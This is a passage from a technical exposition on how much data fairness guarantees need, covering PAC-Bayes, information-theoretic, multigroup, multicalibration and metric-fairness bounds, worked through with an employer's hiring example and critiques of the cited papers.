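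PAC-Bayes bounds replace the complexity of the class with a measure of how far training has moved. Before seeing the data, the employer chooses a prior π, a probability distribution over the classifiers in H. Training produces a second distribution, ρ, and the final classifier is randomized, drawing a member of H from ρ for each applicant. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

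KL(ρ‖π) = the average of ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) over classifiers h drawn from ρ.

Suppose the prior is uniform over a million classifiers. A ρ that always picks the same classifier is at distance ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, from the prior, which equals the class-size term in a uniform convergence bound. A ρ spread evenly over a tenth of the class is at distance 2.3.

Oneto, Donini and Pontil applied this idea to equal opportunity in 2019 and developed it with Shawe-Taylor in 2020. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, extend their bound to any disparity that is a difference between two rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

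gap in disparity ≤ √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√m_a/δ)) / 2m_a ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√m_b/δ)) / 2m_b ),

where m_a and m_b are the numbers of people in the two cells. The error bound has a single term of this kind, with n in the denominator. The table gives both margins for the 20,000 applicants at 95% confidence.

| KL distance | Error | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
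| 100 | 0.052 | 0.49 |
| 250 | 0.080 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | above 1 |

At a distance of 250, the PAC-Bayes margins for the employer's class are about the same as the uniform margins, so PAC-Bayes helps if training stays closer to the prior than that. The small cell still determines the rate, so when the distance is much larger than the logarithmic terms, the disparity margin is 9.4 times the error margin. The disparity bound then needs 89 times as much data to reach the same margin, which is almost exactly the multiple under the uniform bounds.

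PAC-Bayes lets the employer train on everyone and still get a guarantee. But auditing on a held-out half gave a margin of 0.14 for any classifier, and the PAC-Bayes margin is smaller only if the distance between ρ and the prior is below about 1. If the prior is uniform over the class and ρ is uniform over a third of it, the distance is already above that threshold.

In large networks, the distance can easily grow too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution, and training shifts the means but keeps the variances. The distance is then half the sum of the squared shifts, measured in prior standard deviations. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set, the margin passes 1 at a distance of about 2,800. A network with 11 million weights reaches that distance if each weight shifts by 0.022 standard deviations. For the error bound,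 which uses all 162,770 photographs, the margin doesn't pass 1 until the shifts reach about 0.24 standard deviations.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that PAC-Bayes bounds on a model's weights are often vacuous too, and recommends more informative priors. The employer could learn a prior from some of the applicants, but those applicants would no longer count towards m_a and m_b.

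Oneto and colleagues' 2020 paper took another route. Their ρ gives each classifier a weight proportional to

exp( −γ (sample error + λ × sample disparity) ),

and their prior has the same form with the unknown population values. Nobody can compute this prior, but a theorem still limits its distance from ρ. With γ = 100, a classifier whose combined score is five points better gets about 150 times the weight. For the applicants, the limit on the distance is then about 5 if λ = 0 and 117 if λ = 1, mostly because of the small cell. Since the error bound contains the same distance, a small group now widens the guarantee for error as well.

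### A tighter bound for rates near 0 or 1

Bastian and colleagues improve the bound with a different measure of the gap. For a sample rate q and a true rate p, let

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

In a cell of m people, with probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. Solving for p gives a lower and an upper limit on each group's rate. The disparity bound is the larger of A's upper limit minus B's lower limit and B's upper limit minus A's lower limit. Each of the four limits is computed with δ/4 in place of δ.

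The new bound narrows when q is close to 0 or 1, where a rate has little variance, while the older bound has the same width for every q. For a cell of 400 people and a distance of 10, both allow the true rate to be about 15 points above a sample rate of 50%. If the sample rate is 5%, the new bound allows the true rate to be 9 points higher, and if the sample rate is zero, 4 points higher. The same fast rate appeared earlier for nearly noiseless labels. It changes how the sample requirement depends on the tolerance, but m is still the size of the cell.

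Because the bounds hold for every ρ at once, an algorithm can search for the ρ with the best bounds. Bastian and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the error bound and the disparity bound, so each trained model has its own guarantee. Their models are weighted votes of decision stumps, rules that compare one feature with one threshold. The experiments use Adult, COMPAS, the German Credit data on 1,000 borrowers, and MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure. The table gives results for demographic parity between men and women, as percentages averaged over five runs.

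| Data set | Test error | Test disparity | Older bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 42.6 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| COMPAS | 49.4 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| German Credit | 29.4 | 2.9 | 27.8 | 9.9 |
| MEPS | 16.3 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 6.9 |

(The paper's own table appears to print the two bounds under each other's names, since its text describes the new bound as the tighter one. The columns here follow the text.)

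These bounds are far narrower than the uniform ones for the applicants, but the classifiers are poor. The researchers reported whichever model had the lowest disparity bound, regardless of its error. On Adult, rejecting everyone would give an error rate of only 24%. On COMPAS, the randomized classifier is about as accurate as tossing a coin, which would produce no disparity.

On German Credit, approving everyone would be wrong about 30% of the time, so the trained classifier probably approves nearly everyone. Both groups' rates are then close to 1, where the new measure helps most. For equal opportunity, the bound falls from 33.7% to 8.2%, even though the training data contain only about 160 women with good credit. The bound would improve much less for an employer who needs to select about half of the applicants.

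### Disparity that a randomized classifier can hide

All the bounds in that table apply to a randomized classifier, which draws one of several classifiers at random for each person. Its disparity can be much lower than that of the classifiers it draws from, as Bastian and colleagues show with an example of two classifiers. One selects everyone in group A and no one in group B, the other does the reverse, and ρ gives each a probability of 1/2. Everyone then has a 50% chance of selection, so the randomized classifier has a disparity of 0, while each of the two classifiers has a disparity of 1.

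Whether this harms anyone depends on how often the employer draws a classifier. If it draws separately for each applicant, the two groups have equal chances. But if it draws one classifier and uses it for a whole hiring round, everyone it selects comes from the same group.

An employer who wants to avoid lotteries can use a majority vote, which selects an applicant if most of the weight in ρ favours selection. The vote's error is at most twice the randomized classifier's error, because the vote is wrong only when at least half of the weight is wrong. No such inequality holds for a difference between two rates. Bastian and colleagues therefore bound each group's rate separately. If r is the vote's selection rate in a group, the randomized classifier's rate there is

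s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) r,

where s₁ is the average share of the weight in favour of selection among people the vote selects, and s₀ is the same average among people it rejects. Solving for r gives the vote's rate, but s₁ and s₀ are unknown, so the bound assumes the worst values that the weights permit.

With five equally weighted voters, a selected person has at least three of the five votes and a rejected person at most two. Even if the employer knew that the randomized classifier's selection rate was exactly 50%, the majority vote's selection rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. More applicants would not narrow this range. If one voter has 95% of the weight, the range is only 47% to 53%. The researchers therefore adjust the weights after training to make close votes rarer. The table shows their results for majority votes, again as percentages for demographic parity by gender.

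| Data set | Test error | Test disparity | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.3 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| COMPAS | 36.3 | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| German Credit | 29.4 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| MEPS | 15.1 | 4.5 | 39.8 |

On Adult and COMPAS, the votes are much more accurate than the randomized classifiers but less fair. The bound for MEPS is almost nine times the measured disparity. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the weight adjustments work less well on MEPS because it has the most features, 41.

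### Information that the model keeps about its data

The bounds in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* depend on how much information the trained model W contains about the training applicants' features and groups V, measured by the mutual information I(W;V). This mutual information is zero if the algorithm doesn't use the data, and at most ln N for a class of N classifiers. Labels don't enter the demographic-parity bound directly, because selection rates don't depend on them.

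The usual argument for error takes one example at a time. Sample error is an average of individual mistakes, so the overall gap is an average of individual gaps, each of which depends only on the information the model contains about one person. A disparity doesn't split up this way, because one person's data isn't enough to compute a difference between two groups' rates. An earlier technique for such quantities uses only the fact that a disparity lies between 0 and 1, and gives a bound of √(2I(W;V)) for the whole sample. This bound is already above 1 when the information I(W;V) is 1, and a larger sample doesn't shrink it unless the information falls.

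The paper instead asks how far the disparity can move when one person's record changes. If n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, Theorem 1, applied to the whole sample, bounds the average gap by

√( (n/2) · E[ (1/(n₀+2) + 1/(n₁+2))² ] · I(W;V) ).

The sum inside the brackets is the group-balance term, which is why the paper favours groups of equal size. The 2s prevent division by zero. For the employer's applicants, the bound is 0.056√I, and the corresponding bound on error is 0.005√I.

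A small group increases the sample requirement even more here than in the uniform bound. When its share P is small, the formula behaves like √(I/n)/P, so the sample requirement grows like 1/P². The proof assumes the largest possible change for all n people, although changing the decision on a member of group A moves the disparity by only 1/18,000. With fixed group sizes, using each person's own influence instead would give a bound of √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) I/2 ), or 0.017√I, and remove the extra factor of 1/P from the sample requirement. The paper's bound for equalized odds calculates everyone's influence from the size of the smallest cell and comes to 0.50√I, a hundred times the error bound.

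For a class of a million classifiers, the information is at most 13.8 nats, which gives a bound of 0.21 for demographic parity. Uniform convergence over the same class gives 0.09 with 95% confidence. The information bound is lower only if the information is below about 2.6 nats, and even then it limits the average gap over many training samples, not the gap for the employer's one sample.

The paper's population disparity is an average over fresh samples, so it includes sampling noise. Apart from the small effect of the added 2s, it can't be below the true disparity, as usually defined. An upper limit on it is therefore also an upper limit on the true disparity, though slightly higher than necessary.

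I(W;V) is hard to estimate for a neural network and can be infinite. In the paper's computable version, a coin toss decides which member of each of n hypothetical pairs of applicants goes into the training set. Theorem 5 then uses only the information that a difference between two measured disparities gives about one of the coin tosses, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

As printed, this theorem can't be right for the whole sample. It would limit the average gap for the applicants to about 0.09 for every algorithm. But an algorithm could memorise its training applicants, select a fifth of each group from them, and then select every new applicant in group A and none in group B. If no two applicants have identical records, its disparity is about 0 in training and about 1 on new people. The small factor in the formula would be justified if the model were independent of all the coins,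 but the formula measures the model's dependence on only one coin.

The theorem also allows smaller subsets of the sample, but the average disparity of the subsets can differ from the disparity of the whole sample. For example, if an employer selects one of two applicants in each group, the disparity is zero. Of the four possible pairs with one applicant from each group, two have a disparity of 1 and two have a disparity of 0, so the average is 1/2.

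The experiments on COMPAS and Adult used Theorem 5 and its counterpart for equalized odds. The paper reports that the estimates followed the measured gaps closely, with a strongly linear relationship for demographic parity on COMPAS. The estimates may therefore be a useful indicator of overfitting for the methods tested, though they are not a guarantee.

The paper's batch-balancing experiment also doesn't test the group-balance term, because balancing the batches doesn't change the number of women in the sample. On the Adult dataset, one fairness method had a test disparity of 0.037 to 0.039 at every sample size from 7,500 to 20,000, and balancing halved it. The original disparity barely changed as the sample grew, so it probably didn't come from overfitting, and balancing must have helped in some other way.

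### Using the larger group to narrow the class

Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, use data from people outside the small group. They study training that minimises a combination of the groups' average losses, such as a weighted average or the loss of the worst-off group. A classifier that does badly on group A can't minimise a combination that counts group A heavily. Group A's data therefore rule out much of H, and group B's sample is needed only to test the classifiers that remain.

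Suppose the employer weights the groups by size, 0.9 and 0.1, and the rule with the lowest sample error in group A has a true error of 20% in group B. Then, at 95% confidence, training can't return a rule whose sample error in group A is more than about 2.6 points above the lowest, because even zero sample error in group B would not make up the difference.

The remaining class must not depend on group B's sample, or the standard theorem would no longer apply. Cousins and colleagues therefore define it with group A's sample and group B's unknown population, then enclose it in a slightly larger class, Ĥ_B, that they can compute. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the gap between group B's sample error and its population error is at most

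2R(Ĥ_B) + 2√( ln(1/δ) / 2m_B ),

where R(Ĥ_B) is the Rademacher complexity of the smaller class on group B's own m_B people.

The last term still depends only on group B. It is 0.07 for the group's 2,000 members at 95% confidence overall, so group A's data could at best reduce the bound for the employer's full class from 0.29 to 0.07. An audit also removes the complexity term, whether or not the groups are alike.

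In a simulated linear regression with a weighted average of the losses, the restriction had these effects:

| Group | People | Complexity of the full class | Complexity after restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.183 | 0.135 |

For the smallest group, the reduction has about the same effect as using 80% more data with the full class. The smallest group's complexity is still about three times that of the largest group.

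A second simulation used logistic regression with 15 features and up to 32,768 people, split 75%, 20% and 5% among three groups. The groups followed similar rules, which favours sharing data. The shared model almost always had a lower test loss on the two smaller groups than models trained on each group alone, but at the largest sample size, with about 1,640 people in the smallest group, that group's own model did better.

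When training minimised a weighted average of the losses, the new bounds matched the old ones in small samples and were narrower only in larger ones. When it minimised the worst-off group's loss, the new bounds were narrower at every sample size and appeared to shrink faster. The improvement was greatest for the largest group, at about a factor of ten.

These bounds cover each group's loss, not the disparity between groups. An employer could bound equalized odds by treating the four combinations of group and label as the groups, so that each loss is a mistake rate, and then adding two margins. The result would apply to a classifier that minimises the combined loss, not to one trained under a fairness constraint.

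The method also depends on how a classifier's behaviour on one group limits its behaviour on the other. A linear rule that ignores group membership uses the same weights for everyone, so group A's data provide a lot of information about how it treats group B. The rival classifiers in Woodworth and colleagues' lower bound differ only on qualified members of group B, so group A's data can't rule out any of them, however many members of group A the employer adds. A neural network that can recognise group B from its input features may also be able to change how it treats group B without changing how it treats group A.

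## What happens to the requirement when there are many groups?

An employer who compares only groups A and B can miss disparities between smaller groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects all the Black men and white women, and nobody else, from a population split evenly by race and gender. It selects half of each race and half of each gender, so separate checks on race and gender show no disparity. To detect the disparity between subgroups, the employer has to check combinations of attributes, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no attribute added.

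### A finite list of groups

Suppose the employer has a finished classifier and wants to know the selection rate of each of K groups to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that all K estimates are that close. The union bound splits δ between the groups, so a group with m members has a margin of

√( ln(2K/δ) / 2m ).

The table assumes that the groups are all the combinations of some yes-or-no attributes, and that they are equally common.

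| Attributes | Groups | People needed per group | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 880 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,010 | 4,060 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,430 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,120 | 2.2 million |

Going from one attribute to ten multiplies the number of people needed per group by only 2.4, because K appears only inside the logarithm. The total number of applicants needed grows more than a thousandfold, almost entirely because each group's share falls. If the same data are also used to choose the classifier, the logarithm matters even less. For the employer's class, covering 1,024 groups instead of one raises the requirement per group from about 52,000 to 61,000.

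Groups in real data are rarely the same size. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (Balashankar and Lees, 2019) splits the Adult income data by race and gender and finds 19,174 white men but only 2,129 Black women. The German Credit data contain no women recorded as single, so we cannot use a bound to predict how a classifier would treat them.

### Groups defined by rules

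Kearns and colleagues go beyond finite lists of groups by defining groups with a family G of rules, such as all linear threshold rules on a set of protected attributes. The family has to be limited, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

They also change what the constraint measures. For a group g with share P, they limit the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate, multiplied by P. This weighted violation equals

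| Pr(selected and in g) − P × Pr(selected) |.

All the probabilities in this expression are averages over the whole population, so the small denominator disappears. With w for the VC dimension of G and v for that of the classifiers, their Theorem 2.11 bounds the gap between the sample and population values, for every classifier and group at once, by a constant times

√( ((v + w) ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

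The dimensions add because a person counts as "selected and in g" only if a classifier selects them and a group rule places them in g. The number of ways to mark n people is therefore at most the number of labellings from H times the number from G, and the logarithm of this product is the sum of the two logarithms.

The corresponding bound on error contains only v. If the employer uses a linear rule on four features, v is 5. Kearns and colleagues run an experiment with linear groups on 18 protected attributes, for which w is 19. With these values, controlling the weighted violations takes about five times as much data as controlling error, ignoring constants. If v were 1,000, the same groups would increase the data needed by only 2%.

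Holding out data removes v from the bound, since the classifier is then fixed, but w remains because the auditor is still searching for the worst group. That search can also be slow. A group with a large weighted violation is a rule that helps predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes, so finding one is a learning problem. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this problem in polynomial time, even for simple families such as linear rules. In practice they use ordinary regression as a heuristic. After proving the bound, they treat the sample as the population, so their experiments don't test generalisation.

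### What small groups lose

The weighting avoids the 1/P factor by loosening the limit for small groups. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted violation, a group with a 50% share can be at most 2 percentage points from the overall selection rate. Group B, with a 10% share, can be 10 points away. A group with a share of 1% or less cannot break the limit, even if the employer rejects all its members. Woodworth and colleagues rejected joint probabilities as a measure of disparity for the same reason.

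The weighted guarantee can mean very little when there are many groups. With the 1,024 groups in the table, about 2,120 applicants in total are enough to estimate the probability of "selected and in g" to within 0.05 for every group. But each group makes up less than 0.1% of the population, so the margin is about 50 times the largest value the probability could have.

To control a small group's actual selection rate to within t, the employer has to control its weighted violation to within tP. With that tolerance, the theorem gives a sample size that grows like 1/P². Conditioning on the number of group members in the sample reduces this to 1/P. The weighted measure therefore saves data only if the employer accepts weaker protection for small groups.

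### Minimising the worst group's error

Another approach gives every group equal importance and limits the highest error among them. In multi-distribution learning, a learner can draw examples from each of k groups and looks for a classifier with

the largest group error ≤ the lowest value of that maximum in H + ε.

This doesn't limit disparity directly, so if one group's labels are harder to predict, its error may stay ten points above the others'. The sample sizes again leave out the effort of finding members of rare groups.

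*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) compares fixed and adaptive sampling. When H contains a perfect classifier, a sampling plan fixed in advance needs order vk/ε examples in total, about the same as learning each group separately. A learner that chooses which groups to sample as it goes needs only (v + k)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Without a perfect classifier, the best known fixed plans use vk/ε² examples, and adaptive ones use (v + k)/ε².

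Suppose one group is varied and takes about v examples to learn, while the others take only a few each. If nobody knows beforehand which group is the difficult one, a fixed plan has to draw v examples from every group. An adaptive learner can draw a few from each, find out which groups it has already learned, and draw its remaining examples from the others.

When a perfect classifier exists, each round of the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues trains a classifier on a weighted mixture of the groups, tests it on a small fresh sample from each group, and gives more weight to the groups where the classifier did badly. The final classifier is a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds. About ln k rounds reduce the total number of samples to (v + k)/ε. Just four rounds reduce it to (v√k + k)/ε, which matters if each round of data collection takes months. Without a perfect classifier,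 their algorithm needs about √k rounds.

### Label noise and the cost of testing

When labels are nearly noiseless, accuracy benefits from the fast rate 1/ε. For a single group, this rate survives a moderate amount of noise. If the best possible classifier belongs to H and is wrong about any kind of person with probability at most η, where η is below 1/2, learning takes about v/(ε(1 − 2η)) examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, ask whether the fast rate also survives when k groups share the same best classifier. They show that it does not. With a constant noise level such as η = 1/4, any method needs at least order

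v/ε + k × min(1/ε², v/ε)

examples, even if it may return a different classifier for each group.

The second term is the number of examples needed for testing. With many groups, the learner has to find out which ones a shared classifier serves badly, whereas with one group it can return its best classifier without measuring how good it is. Telling an error of η from one of η + ε is like telling apart two coins with those biases, and it takes on the order of (η + ε)/ε² examples per group. The learner can instead learn each group separately and compare the results, which takes about v/ε examples per group. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method needs fewer examples than the better of these two.

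The table applies their upper bounds, without constants or logarithms, to 50 groups, a class with v = 100 and ε = 0.02.

| Examples needed | No label noise | A quarter of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 groups, adaptive sampling | 7,500 | 44,000 |
| 50 groups, learned separately | 250,000 | 500,000 |

Without noise, protecting all 50 groups takes 1.5 times as much data as learning one, but with noise it takes more than four times as much, and that ratio grows as ε shrinks. The fast rate holds only when the noise is about as low as the tolerance, because testing then needs at most about 2/ε samples per group.

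These figures apply when the learner knows the noise level and therefore what error to aim for. If it has to match each group's unknown lowest error, Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the total must also include a term of order k√v/ε.

### Multicalibration

Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no decision. Such a score is calibrated if it is correct on average at each level, so that among applicants with a score of 0.3, about 30% are qualified. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a family as well. The usual measure for a group g adds up the errors over all the scores s that the predictor uses:

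Σ over s of | E[ 1{person in g} × 1{score = s} × (s − Y) ] |.

The multicalibration error is the largest of these sums across the groups. Like the measure of Kearns and colleagues, it averages over the whole population, so it gives small groups less weight. With a limit of 0.02, every score for a group that makes up 10% of the population could be 20 percentage points too high.

Calibration without groups is easy, because a predictor that gives everyone the same score, equal to the overall share of positive labels, is perfectly calibrated. Estimating that share to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. In the employer's population, 20% of both groups are qualified, so a constant score of 0.2 would also be calibrated within each group.

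With a fixed number of groups, the number of examples needed still grows as 1/ε². Overlapping groups divide the population into at most 2^|G| parts, and the learner can estimate the average label in every part, which takes order 2^|G|/ε² examples in total. But *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the exponent rises from 2 to 3 once the number of groups grows with 1/ε, even if it grows only like a power of ln(1/ε). Order 1/ε³ examples are then necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of groups is at most some fixed power of 1/ε.

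This threshold applies as ε approaches zero. At ε = 0.05, the formula for a fixed number of groups is below 1/ε³ only for four groups or fewer, again ignoring constants. With ten groups, it is below 1/ε³ only if ε is below 0.001. When the number of groups grows very slowly, the best formula in terms of both the number of groups and the tolerance is still unknown.

### Where the third power comes from

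The upper bound comes from balancing two errors. Suppose a learner estimates everyone's probability well and rounds it to one of K scores. Rounding adds an error of about 1/K. If n people are spread evenly over the scores, each score has n/K people, and the noise in their average label is about √(K/n). The sum of the two errors is smallest, at about n^(−1/3), when K is about n^(1/3). An error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε³ examples, with 1/ε² people at each of 1/ε scores. For ε = 0.05, that is 20 scores with 400 people each, or 8,000 people, whereas plain calibration takes 400.

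The lower bound shows that a learner can't avoid this by giving different people the same score and letting their errors cancel. Its proof divides the population into about m = 1/ε equally common types, ordered so that the probability of a positive label rises from one type to the next. The probabilities also include shifts of order 1/m, in a pattern the learner doesn't know.

The proof then chooses a small family of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every set of the form "the first i types". Because the probabilities rise, any given score is too high for the first types and too low for the rest. These errors therefore show up within the groups even when they cancel on average. A predictor with low multicalibration error must be close to the true probability for most types, so the hidden pattern can be recovered from its scores. Detecting a shift of 1/m takes about m² people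 of that type, so m types take about m³ people, or about 1/ε³.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) finds a similar separation for a learner that must predict each case's outcome before seeing it, without assuming that the cases come from one population. Over T cases, the best method's total multicalibration error grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The best exponent for plain calibration is not yet known, but it is below 2/3 and at least about 0.544.

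The rate for multicalibration contains no term for the complexity of the classifiers, because the learner may return any function. Learning an accurate classifier from a class H of VC dimension v takes order v/ε² samples, so multicalibration needs more data than accuracy only if v is below about 1/ε, which is 20 when the tolerance ε is 0.05. A multicalibrated predictor may still be much less accurate than the best classifier in H if the groups don't capture the useful features.

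Earlier work reviewed in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses Rademacher and VC bounds to limit the gap between sample and population multicalibration error for every predictor in a class. Such a bound can hold even if all of the predictors are badly calibrated.

### Changing what has to be calibrated

The first method to reach the 1/ε³ rate returned a randomized predictor, which can give two identical applicants different scores. Fixing the random choices in advance may not preserve calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of the population always has label 0 and the other half always has label 1. People in the first half get a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and the second half has the reverse probabilities. Both scores are then exactly calibrated, but if everyone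 within each half gets the same one of these scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

The problem arises only when many people have identical features. Noarov and Roth solve it by restricting the scores for common types of people to a confidence interval around their observed average label. The resulting predictor involves no randomness and needs order

1/ε³ + ln|G|/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The number of groups thus affects only the smaller power of 1/ε. Earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶.

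Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that needs less data. It requires calibration over the whole population and scores that are right on average within each group, but it does not check each score level inside the groups. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) shows that this takes order 1/ε^(5/2) samples for a moderate number of groups if the predictor may be randomized. A deterministic predictor takes order 1/ε^(8/3) samples when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε.

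Predicting more than an average takes more examples. A hospital might want to predict both the mean and the variance of a patient's length of stay. Variance can be impossible to multicalibrate by itself. If half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two, the variance within each type is 0, but the variance among all patients with a predicted variance of 0 is 1/4. Predicting the mean as well separates the two types. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (August 2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that multicalibrating k linked quantities of this kind takes on the order of 1/ε^(k+2) examples when k is at least 2. A grid with 1/ε values for each quantity has 1/ε^k cells, and each cell needs about 1/ε² examples.

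The table shows these orders without constants or logarithms, for a moderate number of groups.

| Requirement | Examples | For ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, no groups | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 |
| Multicalibration of the mean | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Mean and variance | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 3.2 million |

### The cost of checking a predictor

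For an infinite family of groups with VC dimension w, the rate becomes 1/ε³ + w/ε². To reach this rate, the learner must go through a finite list of groups that approximates the whole family, and this list can be exponentially long. A practical learner would instead use an optimiser that finds the group that best fits a given pattern.

Okoroafor (2026) shows in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that relying on an optimiser instead of listing the groups saves computation but uses more data. With a polynomial number of calls to the optimiser, w/ε³ examples are enough. When w is between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε, no method with the same access can use fewer examples, up to logarithmic factors. For w = 50 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give 28,000 examples for a learner that lists the groups and 400,000 for one that relies on the optimiser.

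Okoroafor also studies how a regulator could measure the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor. If the predictor uses m different scores, order (w + m)/ε² examples are enough. With 1/ε scores, this is the same formula as for learning a new predictor, so it gives 28,000 again. Unlike in an audit of two groups, checking with this method takes no fewer examples than learning, because the auditor has to search over groups and over the direction of the error at each score. The best lower bound for this task is only of order √w/ε², so a method that needs fewer examples may exist.

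Even with enough data, estimating the multicalibration error can be computationally infeasible. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate it to within a small constant factor. This is true even for some families of groups in which finding the best-fitting group is quick. For those families, learning a multicalibrated predictor takes less computation than measuring the error of an existing one.

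Estimates from finite samples also tend to be too high. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measured the multicalibration error of the known true probabilities in simulated peer-review and credit-risk data, using ten score ranges and about 50 groups. This error is exactly zero in the population, but the estimate was positive at every sample size tested. Measured disparities have the same upward bias, and taking the maximum over many groups makes it worse.

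### Fairness between similar individuals

Some fairness requirements don't use groups. Metric fairness uses a measure d(x, x′) of how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A predictor h assigns each person a probability of selection, and perfect metric fairness requires |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people.

A finite sample can't guarantee this for every pair, because the predictor may discriminate against a group too small to appear in the sample. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore allow a small share τ of violations and a small slack γ:

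Pr( |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ) ≤ τ,

where x and x′ are two people drawn at random.

The pairs in a sample aren't independent, since each of 20,000 applicants belongs to 19,999 pairs. Rothblum and Yona therefore divide the sample into 10,000 pairs that share no applicants. For a predictor that the employer finished before seeing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the gap between the sample and population shares of violations by 0.014. The same inequality bounds the gap in error rates by 0.0096, so metric fairness needs only twice as much data as accuracy for the same bound. There is no 1/P factor, because every applicant belongs to a pair.

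Training on the same sample requires a bound over the whole class. A violation is all or nothing, so a tiny change in h can turn a fair pair into an unfair one, and the usual Rademacher argument fails. Rothblum and Yona replace this jump with a steep slope. If the slope spreads the jump over a width ε_γ, it multiplies the Rademacher complexity by about 1/ε_γ and adds ε_γ to the slack. For a class with complexity r/√n, their Theorem 1.3 shows that order

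r² ln(1/δ) / (ε_τ² ε_γ²)

examples are enough. With high probability, every predictor in the class that satisfies the requirement on the sample with τ and γ then satisfies it in the population with τ + ε_τ and γ + ε_γ.

With both tolerances at 0.1 and the employer's r = 5, this is about 750,000 applicants before constants, compared with 7,500 for an error tolerance of 0.1. Rothblum and Yona still describe the sample complexity as comparable to that of ordinary learning. Their Theorem 1.4 gives order r² ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the smallest of the tolerances on error, violations and slack. They present it as a consequence of Theorem 1.3, but Theorem 1.3 has the product of the two squared tolerances in the denominator, which gives the larger figure.

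As with weighted violations, a fixed predictor requires little data, but the protection is weaker. If one pair in a hundred is allowed to be unfair, the employer could treat every qualified member of group B worse than every qualified member of group A, because only 0.72% of random pairs consist of one person from each of these cells.

Balashankar and Lees apply the bound to each subgroup separately, which protects small groups better but makes the required total depend on their shares again. They treat the formula as giving the minimum sample size, although it gives a sufficient one. They use it only to rank subgroups of the Adult data by how many examples each would need for a linear model. Black men ranked first, with only 2,616 records, so they recommend collecting more data on this group. Their complexity estimate for the group is 2.998, but under the definition used for the employer's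 class, the complexity of predictions between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5. When realistic data collection can't supply enough examples of a subgroup, they recommend human intervention and individual definitions of fairness.
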